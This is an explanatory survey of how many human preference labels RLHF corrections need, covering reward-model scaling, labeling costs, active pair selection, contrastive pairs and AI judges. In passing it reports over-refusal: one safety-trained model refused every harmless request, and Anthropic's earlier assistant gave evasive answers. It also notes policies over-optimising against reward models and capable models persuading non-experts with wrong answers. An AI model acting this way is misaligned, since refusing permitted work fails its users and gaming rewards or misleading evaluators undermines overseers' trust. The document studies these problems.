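Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained larger reward models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, on far more data. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used the votes there as labels. As the data grew, all three models got better at detecting planted errors and irrelevant answers. On questions with correct answers, the smallest model never improved, while the largest improved on every test. More data did not help models of any size on tests of subjective preference.

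Wang and colleagues suspect that style accounts for part of this. Early in training, a reward model got 82% of pairs right when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Most of its later improvement came on pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer. Larger models relied less on length, which should help when training a model to drop closing offers, since the answer without one is usually shorter.

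The researchers also trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets without the forum votes. The table shows how accurately these models predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena, after an adjustment for style.

| Reward model | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 72 billion parameters | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

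The larger model did better with 7,000 comparisons than the smaller one did with 100,000. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this result doesn't isolate how many fewer labels a larger model needs. Trained people labeled the smallest dataset, while the 100,000 comparisons came from a dataset of AI rankings. But the larger model gained more from each dataset than the smaller one did.

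Training on forum votes first helped most when there were few comparisons. On a test of judging code, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% with 7,000 comparisons, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% with 800,000.

A larger reward model still has limits. Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling on how much M comparisons can improve a policy, however the developer fits the reward model:

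gain ≤ σ · √( 2 log(1 + 2pM) )

Here σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The formula does not include the number of parameters. In the experiments, the best achievable gain followed this square-root-of-a-logarithm shape for reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The experiments involved selecting among answers from an existing model and did not include training a policy.

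The ceiling is not strict for real language models, because the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. A language model can generalise from one answer to another, and a larger model may do so better.

### What changes when the policy is larger

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a reward model of only 12 million. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. Both policies reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. It didn't learn faster either, and it moved slightly less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter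 reward model gave similar results, but two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested policies from 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The smaller gain doesn't show that larger models need more labels, though it is sometimes taken to mean that they are harder to correct. The largest policy was already better at the tests, and a reward model about a sixth of its size may not have been able to improve it much.

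The result may not carry over to small corrections. A 200-billion-parameter assistant can be excellent at mathematics and still end one in five answers with an unwanted offer of further help, in which case it has as much room to improve on this behavior as a small assistant with the same habit.

Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped modestly on reasoning. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the policy's average score from 52.3 to 53.5 when each prompt had four rollouts. But the smaller reward model worked better on AlignBench, a test of general chat preferences. The researchers suggest that the larger one had overfitted noise in people's choices. This result and the flat results on subjective tests in *WorldPM* give reason to doubt that a bigger reward model can make up for labelers who disagree or don't pay attention.

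Raychev and colleagues found an exception to the finding that policy size has little effect on over-optimisation. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and then got worse. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run of about 460 steps. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better and did not peak sooner.

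The two studies are not directly comparable, because the OpenAI study located the peak by KL divergence and this one by training steps. But if larger policies do start to over-optimize against their reward models sooner, developers will have to stop training earlier or collect fresh comparisons more often. This is the most plausible way for a larger policy to require more labels.

### Larger models need smaller changes

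Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models reach a given pre-training loss with fewer tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Larger models also seem to need less data when developers adapt them after training.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) measured how many adjustable numbers a new task really requires. Instead of changing all the parameters separately, the method writes them as

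θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ contains the original parameters, z is a short list of numbers to train, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those few numbers across the whole network. The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of z that gets close to the performance of full training. For RoBERTa, an early language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of full performance on one task. Larger models tended to have a smaller intrinsic dimension.

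This may be related to the amount of data needed. In statistical bounds like the paper's, the gap between performance on the training examples and on new ones grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is now the intrinsic dimension and n is the number of examples. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of parameters. If k is smaller in a larger model, the same guarantee needs fewer examples.

In 2026, Morris and colleagues found the same trend with reinforcement learning. The larger the model, the fewer parameters they had to train to reach 95% of its peak performance on grade-school mathematics. They expect that models with trillions of parameters may be trainable for many tasks by changing only a handful of them. One explanation they offer is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The same explanation may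 apply to small corrections, since these are often changes of style.

Neither result measures how many labels are needed. A change that takes 26 bytes to store can still take thousands of noisy comparisons to identify, just as a yes-or-no question can take a large poll to settle.

There is more direct evidence about data from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of unseen problems that a model got wrong followed

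log(error) = −k · log(data) + constant, with k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where N is the number of parameters, k is now the speed of learning, and K and N₀ are fitted constants. Halving the error takes 2^(1/k) times as much data, so a larger k means that the model needs less. The formula makes k rise with model size and level off towards K. In the experiments, the extra benefit became small above about 32 billion parameters. Llama models followed the same form.

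Tan and colleagues could also reuse each problem up to 25 times without significantly hurting performance, provided the total amount of training stayed the same. At 100 repeats, the model began to overfit. Repeating comparisons was useless in the OpenAI result, but the data were different. A repeated mathematics problem produces new rollouts, each of which a program can mark, while a repeated comparison only gives the reward model the same human choice again.

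Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the reward is exact, so it may not carry over to rewards learned from people's choices. The tests also provide little evidence about side effects, though Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics made the larger models worse at a set of logic puzzles.

### How few labels could be enough?

If larger models keep learning more from each example, a correction might eventually need very few labels. A capable model can already recognise an offer of help, so the developer only has to indicate which behaviour to change.

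A developer could also teach the model, without human labels, how people evaluate answers. A few trusted labels might then be enough to make that evaluation the training target. The developer could also use cheap data in earlier rounds of training and save careful human judgements for the last round.

But there are limits to what size can do. Fitted laws for pre-training often take the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/T^b

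where N is the number of parameters, T the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. Even with infinitely many parameters, the last term remains, so more parameters can't fully replace data. The law doesn't apply directly to correcting a pre-trained model, but the 1/d² rule sets a similar floor for models of any size.

Relying on very few labels also has risks. A model that can predict exactly how people will evaluate it may learn to exploit the evaluation. People may give less scrutiny to training data that the model generates for itself, and errors in that data can build up. As people use models for harder and more specialised work, they also have more to specify.

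That last argument is stronger for a model's behaviour as a whole than for a small correction. The instruction "Don't add unneeded offers" does not get longer when the assistant gets larger, though developers may need to check that the correction applies properly in a wider variety of situations.

The answer also affects how developers should work. They can examine each of a few hundred comparisons themselves, but if they need hundreds of thousands, they have to delegate the work and guard against careless or malicious labeling.

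### Computing rises with size

A transformer uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on it. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates each token (two operations per parameter), the frozen starting model computes its probability (two more), and the policy trains on it (six). That makes about 10 operations per parameter for each token. Hou and colleagues also list a reward model and an optional value model. If both are as large as the policy, the total roughly doubles.

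InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts would total 128 million tokens at 500 tokens each. At 10 operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter policy would need about 10¹⁹ operations and an 800-billion-parameter one about 10²¹. A chip sustaining 300 trillion operations per second would take about 9.5 hours for the smaller model and 950 hours for the larger. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the smaller model would cost roughly $30 and the larger $3,000.

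Real training runs cost more than $3,000, because generating text uses chips inefficiently and developers rarely get the settings right on the first attempt. But even several times that amount is far below the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small labeling contract.

Memory use also grows with the size of the model. A common way of training all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's records. That is 128 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters and 12.8 terabytes for 800 billion, not counting memory for the frozen copy of the model or the text. Low-rank adapters avoid most of the gradient and optimiser memory, but the developer still has to run the whole model to produce rollouts.

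Some large models contain many specialised subnetworks and activate only a few for each token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory needed depends on the total number.

The number of rollouts needn't grow with model size, since the simple formula for how many it takes to detect an unwanted offer does not include the number of parameters. Larger models may also learn more from each rollout, which offsets part of the extra computing each one takes. But when Tan and colleagues gave their models equal computing, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could take more training steps.

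### Expert time rises with difficulty

The cost of a competent judgement depends on how hard the answers are to assess. Labelers in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues took about seven minutes per choice. At that pace, the 790 comparisons needed to detect a reward gap of 0.2 would take 92 hours and cost about $1,400 at $15 an hour.

Suppose instead that the developer wants an assistant to point out weak steps in its mathematical proofs. Each comparison might take a specialist an hour and cost perhaps $150. The same 790 comparisons would then cost almost $119,000.

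Labelers with lower wages can cost more overall. By the earlier rule for random label errors, a labeler who is wrong 40% of the time has to supply 16 times as many labels as one who is wrong 10% of the time. If both work at the same speed, the more accurate labeler would cost less overall even at ten times the wage.

If labellers' mistakes are systematic, more labels will not help. A capable model can write wrong answers that persuade most non-experts, whose choices then train it to write more of them. This problem is likely to get worse as models improve. It hardly affects closing offers, which anyone can recognise, so the cost of expertise matters more for improving an assistant's accuracy than for changing its manner.

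### Why people think larger models need more labels

The history of RLHF makes it look as if larger models need more labels. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 judgements to change the style of a model with 774 million parameters. Four years later, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters.

But the goal had also changed, from happier stories to a general assistant. Meta used the same comparisons for several sizes of Llama 2, starting at 7 billion parameters. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, a survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), gives a rule of thumb of at least 100,000 examples for RLHF and at least 10,000 for DPO and similar methods. It gives no separate figures for larger models.

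The evidence therefore suggests that a larger model needs about as many comparisons as a smaller one, or fewer, to learn the same correction from equally good labels. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments applied the same small correction to models of different sizes and counted the human comparisons each one needed.

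## How much can better-chosen comparisons save?

Most of the label counts so far assume that people compare two random answers to a random prompt. Many such pairs waste a labeler's time, because the two answers are effectively the same or because the reward model could already predict the choice. A developer who picks pairs more carefully can get the same result with fewer labels. For general answer quality, the best experiments have cut the number of labels by a factor of six to ten. The saving can be much larger for a small correction, but only if the developer knows in advance what to look for.

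### Collecting comparisons as the model changes

The simplest improvement is online RLHF, in which people compare answers from the current policy (on-policy data) as well as from the starting model. *BPO* (2024) reports that one extra round of labeling raised a model's win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on one task and from 82.2% to 89.1% on another.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain the advantage of online comparisons through coverage, a measure of how well the sampled answers represent those that the best policy would give. If good answers are rare at first, most offline comparisons provide little information about them. With online comparisons, training on the first batch makes good answers somewhat more common, so the second batch contains more of them and the policy learns more from it.

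Their theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let ε be the error the developer will accept and C a constant that is larger when coverage is worse. The number of comparisons grows as C · ln(1/ε) for online DPO, provided each batch is large enough, and as C/ε² for any offline method. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the online expression and multiplies the offline one by 100.

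But people's choices are just as noisy when comparisons are collected online, so the 1/d² rule still applies to any single question about what they prefer. Online collection avoids the extra comparisons needed when answers are sampled from the wrong model. A small correction needs few of those extra comparisons anyway, because most of the assistant's answers already lack the offer.

Online collection can even make a small correction harder to finish. As training reduces the offers from 20% of answers to 1%, the share of random pairs in which only one answer makes the offer falls from 32% to 2%, so each new batch contains less information about the habit.

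### Google DeepMind's exploration algorithm

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined online collection with a deliberate choice of pairs. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, using up to 200,000 prompts and one choice per prompt. For each batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm goes through the same steps:

1. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
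2. The reward model makes 100 separate predictions of the choice for each pair. A shared network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and 100 small networks called heads each turn that list into a score. The heads start from different random values, so their predictions tend to differ most where past choices have not yet settled the question.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm finds the pair whose predicted choice varies most across the heads. The labeler sees only that pair.
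4. The 64 new choices update the reward model, including a separate main head that supplies the scores for training.
5. The policy takes a training step, and the next batch begins.

The variance in step 3 measures how much the heads disagree, not how close the call is. If all 100 heads give answer A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero and the algorithm looks for a better pair. If half give it 90% and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a single choice is good evidence about which half is right. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

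The policy's training signal for answer A, when paired with answer B, is

p − ½ + c

where p is the reward model's probability that A beats B, and c is a small positive constant. This signal multiplies the gradient of log π(A | x), as Ψ did in the earlier formula. Without c, the signals for the two answers would cancel, so that if A got +0.3, B would get −0.3. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding c, which makes the signal for both answers slightly more positive, prevented the collapse without slowing down learning.

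Two other details matter for a small correction. The KL penalty ties the policy to a running average of its own recent versions instead of the starting model, so the policy can drift far over many batches. In addition to the pairs people have judged, the policy trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers and on a second batch of 64 prompts that no labeler sees.

### A measured gain of ten and a projected gain of 1,000

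The algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on choosing comparisons achieved two- to fivefold gains. The same group had done one of those earlier studies, *Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They also used uncertainty to choose comparisons, but improved only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

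The often-quoted gain of 1,000 is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues described the win rate w after n choices with the curve

w = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

and fitted a and b separately for each method. Extending the curves, they projected that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion offline. Since they had only 200,000 training prompts, this extends the offline curve about 5,000-fold beyond the data.

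The projection is also sensitive to b. A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230.

A reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made the choices in the experiment in place of people. It drew each choice at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reproduces ordinary noise but not labeler behaviour such as overlooking a sentence or favouring the answer on the left. The final win rates also came from this simulator.

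With real labelers, training would have to pause after every batch. Twenty thousand choices make 313 batches of 64. If 64 people worked at the same time and took seven minutes per choice, the labeling would take about 37 hours. This is feasible, but harder to organize than Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2.

The experiment used one model size and aimed at better answers in general, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, so the tenfold gain may not carry over to a small correction. Suppose half of the heads predict a reward gap of +0.2 for leaving out a closing offer and the other half predict −0.2. The variance of the predicted choice is then about 0.0025. For a pair where the heads are split between +2 and −2, it is 0.145, or 58 times as much. The algorithm would therefore rarely choose a pair because of its closing offer while the heads' predictions differed more on other pairs.

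### Uncertain pairs or pairs with a large gap?

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine rules for picking pairs and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. For each prompt, a rule picked two answers drawn from a pool of 30 open models, and a large language model judged them. They used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much four of the rules raised average test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

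| Rule for picking the pair | Gain for the DPO model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's answer against a 0.6-billion one's (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap did better than 60,000 random pairs, so a sixth of the labels or fewer were enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to do as well as they did with the full original dataset. This saves only labels, since generating answers with many models takes extra computing.

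Picking the most uncertain pairs worked worse than picking at random for DPO, even though DeepMind's algorithm selects pairs in a very similar way. The two methods probably get different results because they use the pairs differently. DeepMind's algorithm uses human labels on uncertain pairs to improve its reward model, then trains the policy mostly on pairs whose scores are far apart. DPO has no separate reward model, so the same pair has to both reduce uncertainty and provide a strong training example. Uncertain pairs did not hurt reward models in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment, where their small advantage over random pairs was within the noise.

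A large gap is also less useful once the model has learned it. DPO weights each training pair by 1/(1 + e^u), where u is the gap the model already shows in favour of the better answer. The weight is 0.5 when u is 0 and only 0.007 when u is 5. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for pairs with a smaller gap for this reason. *AIR* (2025) found that moderate gaps, of two or three rating points, worked best because they gave a clearer signal than close pairs and led to less overfitting than very unequal ones.

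In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the reward gap that a pair of answers should have with the gap the model already shows, and select the pairs where the model falls furthest short. This fits most of the results, in which a pair is most useful when people clearly prefer one answer and the model does not yet.

Large-gap pairs may also work because the preferred answer is good in itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that improving the preferred answers consistently helped, whatever the quality of the rejected ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a 32-billion-parameter model's output may simply be learning from better answers than its own. But this can't be the whole explanation, because choosing pairs by another of the nine rules, which tended to pair two strong answers, gained only 0.023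 with DPO, about half as much as choosing at random.

Developers already use large-gap pairs in real training. *Olmo 3* (2025) paired answers from the two Qwen models in the last row of the table. The larger model's answers were longer, so the developers filtered the chat data to keep the difference in length within 100 tokens. Because the answers in such pairs differ in almost every way, they are poorly suited to teaching a model about one closing sentence.

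A third approach looks for pairs unlike those that people have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their version DEPO. It represents each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers, and adds a bonus to the training objective proportional to

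√( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )

where V adds up the products ψψᵀ from all past comparisons, plus a small constant term. If n past comparisons differed in the same direction, the bonus in that direction shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which encourages the policy to explore differences that people have rarely judged.

After three rounds of training, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 40.1% for the method of Chen and colleagues described earlier. A reward model supplied the labels. Drawing both answers in a pair from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% when one answer came from the previous round's policy and the other from the starting model.

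In principle, DEPO's bonus would be large for closing offers if few past pairs had differed in them. But DEPO represents an answer by averaging over all its tokens, so a 15-token offer contributes only 3% of the average in a 500-token reply. These methods don't always help even with general quality. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that one uncertainty-based rule had no consistent advantage over random choice.

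### Choosing the prompts

DeepMind's algorithm chooses which answers to compare but not which prompts to use, a choice Asghari and colleagues leave to future work. For a small correction, the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of answers, because many prompts may never lead to the unwanted behaviour.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked prompts by how much the predicted choice varies across pairs of the model's own answers. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the answers are all much the same. They proved that a prompt with low variance can produce only small DPO updates. Training on the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.4% for training on all of them. But to rank the prompts, they needed a reward model already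 trained on other comparisons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues present a method called DOTA in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. Before generating most of the answers, DOTA estimates how strongly each prompt's pair of answers would change the current model, then generates answers only for the most promising prompts. It cut computing by a factor of three without hurting results. A reward model provided the labels, so the method saved no human work.

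A developer who wants fewer closing offers can measure a prompt's value more simply, by the share of its answer pairs in which only one answer ends with an offer. If the assistant adds an offer to a share q of its answers to a prompt, 2q(1 − q) of the pairs will differ in this way. Suppose offers appear in 1% of answers overall, and all of them come from 2% of prompts, where the assistant adds an offer half the time. Half of the pairs for those prompts are useful. The developer can find such prompts by sampling a few answers to every prompt and automatically checking the last sentence of each answer, before any person reads them.

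### Pairs that differ only in the closing offer

The same check can filter pairs. Suppose 2% of random pairs differ in the offer, which people dislike by a gap of 0.2, and the other differences between the answers add a gap of 2 in either direction. As calculated earlier, about 1,900 pairs that differ in the offer are enough if the reward model perfectly predicts the effect of the other differences. A developer would need about 95,000 random pairs to get that many.

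Under the earlier assumptions about chips, generating 95,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $4. Paying people $15 an hour to read all of them, at seven minutes each, would cost about $166,000. At almost no cost, a program can discard the pairs that do not differ in the offer, which leaves people only 1,900 pairs (2%) to read, for about $3,300.

The developer can reduce the number of comparisons further by building the pairs. Deleting the last sentence of the egg answer creates a second answer that differs only in lacking the offer. Because nothing else affects the choice, 790 comparisons are enough.

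| Pairs that people compare | Comparisons needed | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 95,000 | Nothing |
| Random pairs that differ in the offer | 1,900 | A way to detect offers |
| The same answer with and without its offer | 790 | A way to detect and remove offers |
| The same, with labelers told the rule | Fewer than 10 | The rule and where it applies |

The last row uses the earlier example of labelers who follow a written rule 95% of the time and includes only the comparisons needed to tell which version is better.

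Building pairs deliberately also prevents the model from learning unintended lessons. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives the example of one answer that follows instructions A, B, C and D, and another that follows D, E and F. A labeler prefers the first because it follows more instructions, but the model may learn from this choice that following E and F is bad.

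If two answers differ only in the final offer, DPO trains on that difference. Its update is proportional to the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. Both answers begin with the same 485 tokens in the same context, so the gradient terms for those tokens cancel. Training raises the probability of stopping after the cooking time and lowers the probability of the 15 tokens in the offer. The update may still affect other answers.

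Experiments support building pairs this way, although few have changed as little as one sentence. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise about 32,000 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training on pairs of an original and its revision worked better than using pairs of separate answers. It also worked better than pairing the original with a new answer from GPT-4 Turbo, so the improvement did not come only from using a stronger model.

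Those revisions were meant to improve clarity, correctness and engagement at once. An original and its revision differed by 1,108 character edits on average, compared with 1,258 for two separate answers from the same model. Deleting a closing offer would take perhaps 70 character edits. *RLHF-V* (2023) has people correct only the false parts of a model's answers about images, and reports a large improvement in data efficiency using about 1,400 prompts.

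DPO only requires the preferred answer to become more probable relative to the rejected one, so it can make both less probable. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest that nearly identical answers can destabilise training in this way. In their experiments, DPO worked worse on pairs with a smaller difference in rating. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the closest pairs made those pairs helpful.

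They measured the difference in rating, not in wording, so the result is only indirect evidence about pairs in which one answer has a sentence removed. A developer can check for the problem by measuring whether the answer without the offer has become more probable.

### Knowing where the rule applies

Once the developer has decided that the egg answer is better without its offer, people hardly need to compare the two versions. Their judgement is more useful for deciding which other prompts should be answered without an offer. In the landlord example, they should prefer the version with the offer. If the developer builds pairs only from recipes and simple facts, the new data will contain no examples that train the model to keep making useful offers.

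Suppose the developer collects 500 varied prompts and asks three people whether a closing offer would help in each case. This takes 1,500 judgements, about twice the 790 comparisons in the table, but each requires reading only a prompt and one sentence instead of two whole answers. At 30 seconds each, the judgements would take about 12.5 hours and cost less than $200. They would also reveal borderline cases, such as a request for a wedding toast, where some users would welcome an offer to make it funnier.

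The developer then builds pairs on both sides of the boundary. The preferred answer leaves out the offer for the egg question and includes it for the landlord question. Pairs like the landlord one also keep the reward model from simply learning to give short answers higher scores.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labeled as ties to teach the reward model which differences should not affect its score. A tie might be two versions of the egg answer that differ only in their opening sentences, which are equally harmless. A developer who is confident that people would not care about the difference can label these pairs without collecting new comparisons. If the developer is wrong, the training data will contain the mistake, with no human choices to correct it.

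Building pairs also works only for a difference that someone has already noticed. OpenAI could not have built pairs with and without goblins before a researcher spotted the habit. Methods that explore answers more broadly could in principle reveal such a preference without anyone naming it first, but they need many more human choices.

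## Can AI judges replace most of the human labels?

If a developer can write down the rule for closing offers, a language model can apply it in place of human labelers. This model, called a judge, scores how well each rollout follows the rule, and reinforcement learning then runs as before. For behaviour that is easy to describe, a judge can do nearly all of the labeling. People still have to check the judge, and this checking took about 500 labels in one OpenAI project and thousands of expert reviews in a harder case.

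### Sixteen principles instead of harmlessness labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. They wanted to undo a side effect of RLHF: Anthropic's earlier assistant often answered controversial questions with lines such as "I can't answer that", because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, many of them quite similar, and had language models apply them in place of new human labels.

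In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer against a randomly chosen principle, rewrote it, and repeated this several times. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge received both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. A close call could be labeled 55% to 45%, whereas a person's choice records only which answer won. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on them rounded to 0 or 1. The rest of the pipeline was the same as in RLHF.

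The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and about 18,000 more to test 24 versions of the models. In those tests, crowd workers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers had told the testers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, and the people who labelled the older harmlessness data had received no such instruction. But the method's main attraction is that Anthropic could rewrite a few sentences of instructions when it changed its mind about evasiveness, while the old labels still reflected people's earlier preferences.

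After too much training, the assistant started adding reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control over when and how OpenAI's models refuse requests. They broke their policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and training adds a weighted sum to the ordinary reward model's score:

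total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and the matching w is its weight. Each type of request had about 20 such terms. To set the weights, a model wrote four answers of known quality to each prompt, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The researchers then chose weights so that the total reward was highest for the ideal answer and lowest for the forbidden one. About 300 prompts per type of request were enough to set the weights.

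The new human data consisted of 518 answers, which the researchers labeled themselves and used to refine the judge's instructions. They compared the resulting model with one trained on helpfulness data alone and one that also learned from thousands of human safety ratings. The table shows how other members of the team rated the three models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

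| Training data | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and is high only if both are. The rules scored clearly higher than the human ratings but only 1.3 points higher than the model without any safety data, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers cut the human ratings to 518 answers and repeated the test on smaller models with automatic scoring, the human ratings scored 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the rules. Different people had labeled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

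The first model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the test, a failure directly relevant to small corrections. Labelers had rated refusals highly where refusing was right, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it learned to score refusals highly. Safety data made up only about 1% of its training set. Mu and colleagues had to add bad refusals by hand to get a usable model for comparison.

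A rule does not depend on a balanced set of examples in this way. If the policy refuses a harmless request during training, the judge penalises that refusal immediately. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced unnecessary refusals by about 10 percentage points. A developer could correct closing offers in the same way, by keeping the existing reward model and adding one term.

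### Rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since extended the idea from safety rules to quality in general. They usually give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that is often written for a single prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula. An answer earns points for each wanted feature it has and each unwanted feature it lacks, and the reward is those points divided by the total available. Suppose a rubric for the egg question gives 3 points for the right time for a soft yolk, 2 for the right time for a hard yolk and 1 for leaving out an unneeded offer. An answer with both times right scores 5/6, or 0.83, if it includes the offer and 1 if it doesn't.

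*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such rubrics with a judge that gives each answer a single overall rating. Training with rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Rubrics also made small judges more reliable. This is consistent with Mu and colleagues' finding that models judge specific statements more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.

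Large developers now train their main models this way. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot had its model rank its own answers against three kinds of rubric. The first covered the assistant's basic values, the second aimed to stop the model exploiting the reward, and the third was written by staff for particular situations. Moonshot had first used preference datasets to teach the model to judge, so earlier comparisons still shaped the rewards. During training, the company kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers.

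DeepSeek went further with its V4 models, replacing conventional reward models with rubrics and using the policy itself as the judge (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Reinforcement learning improved both the policy's judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but does not give a number.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers.

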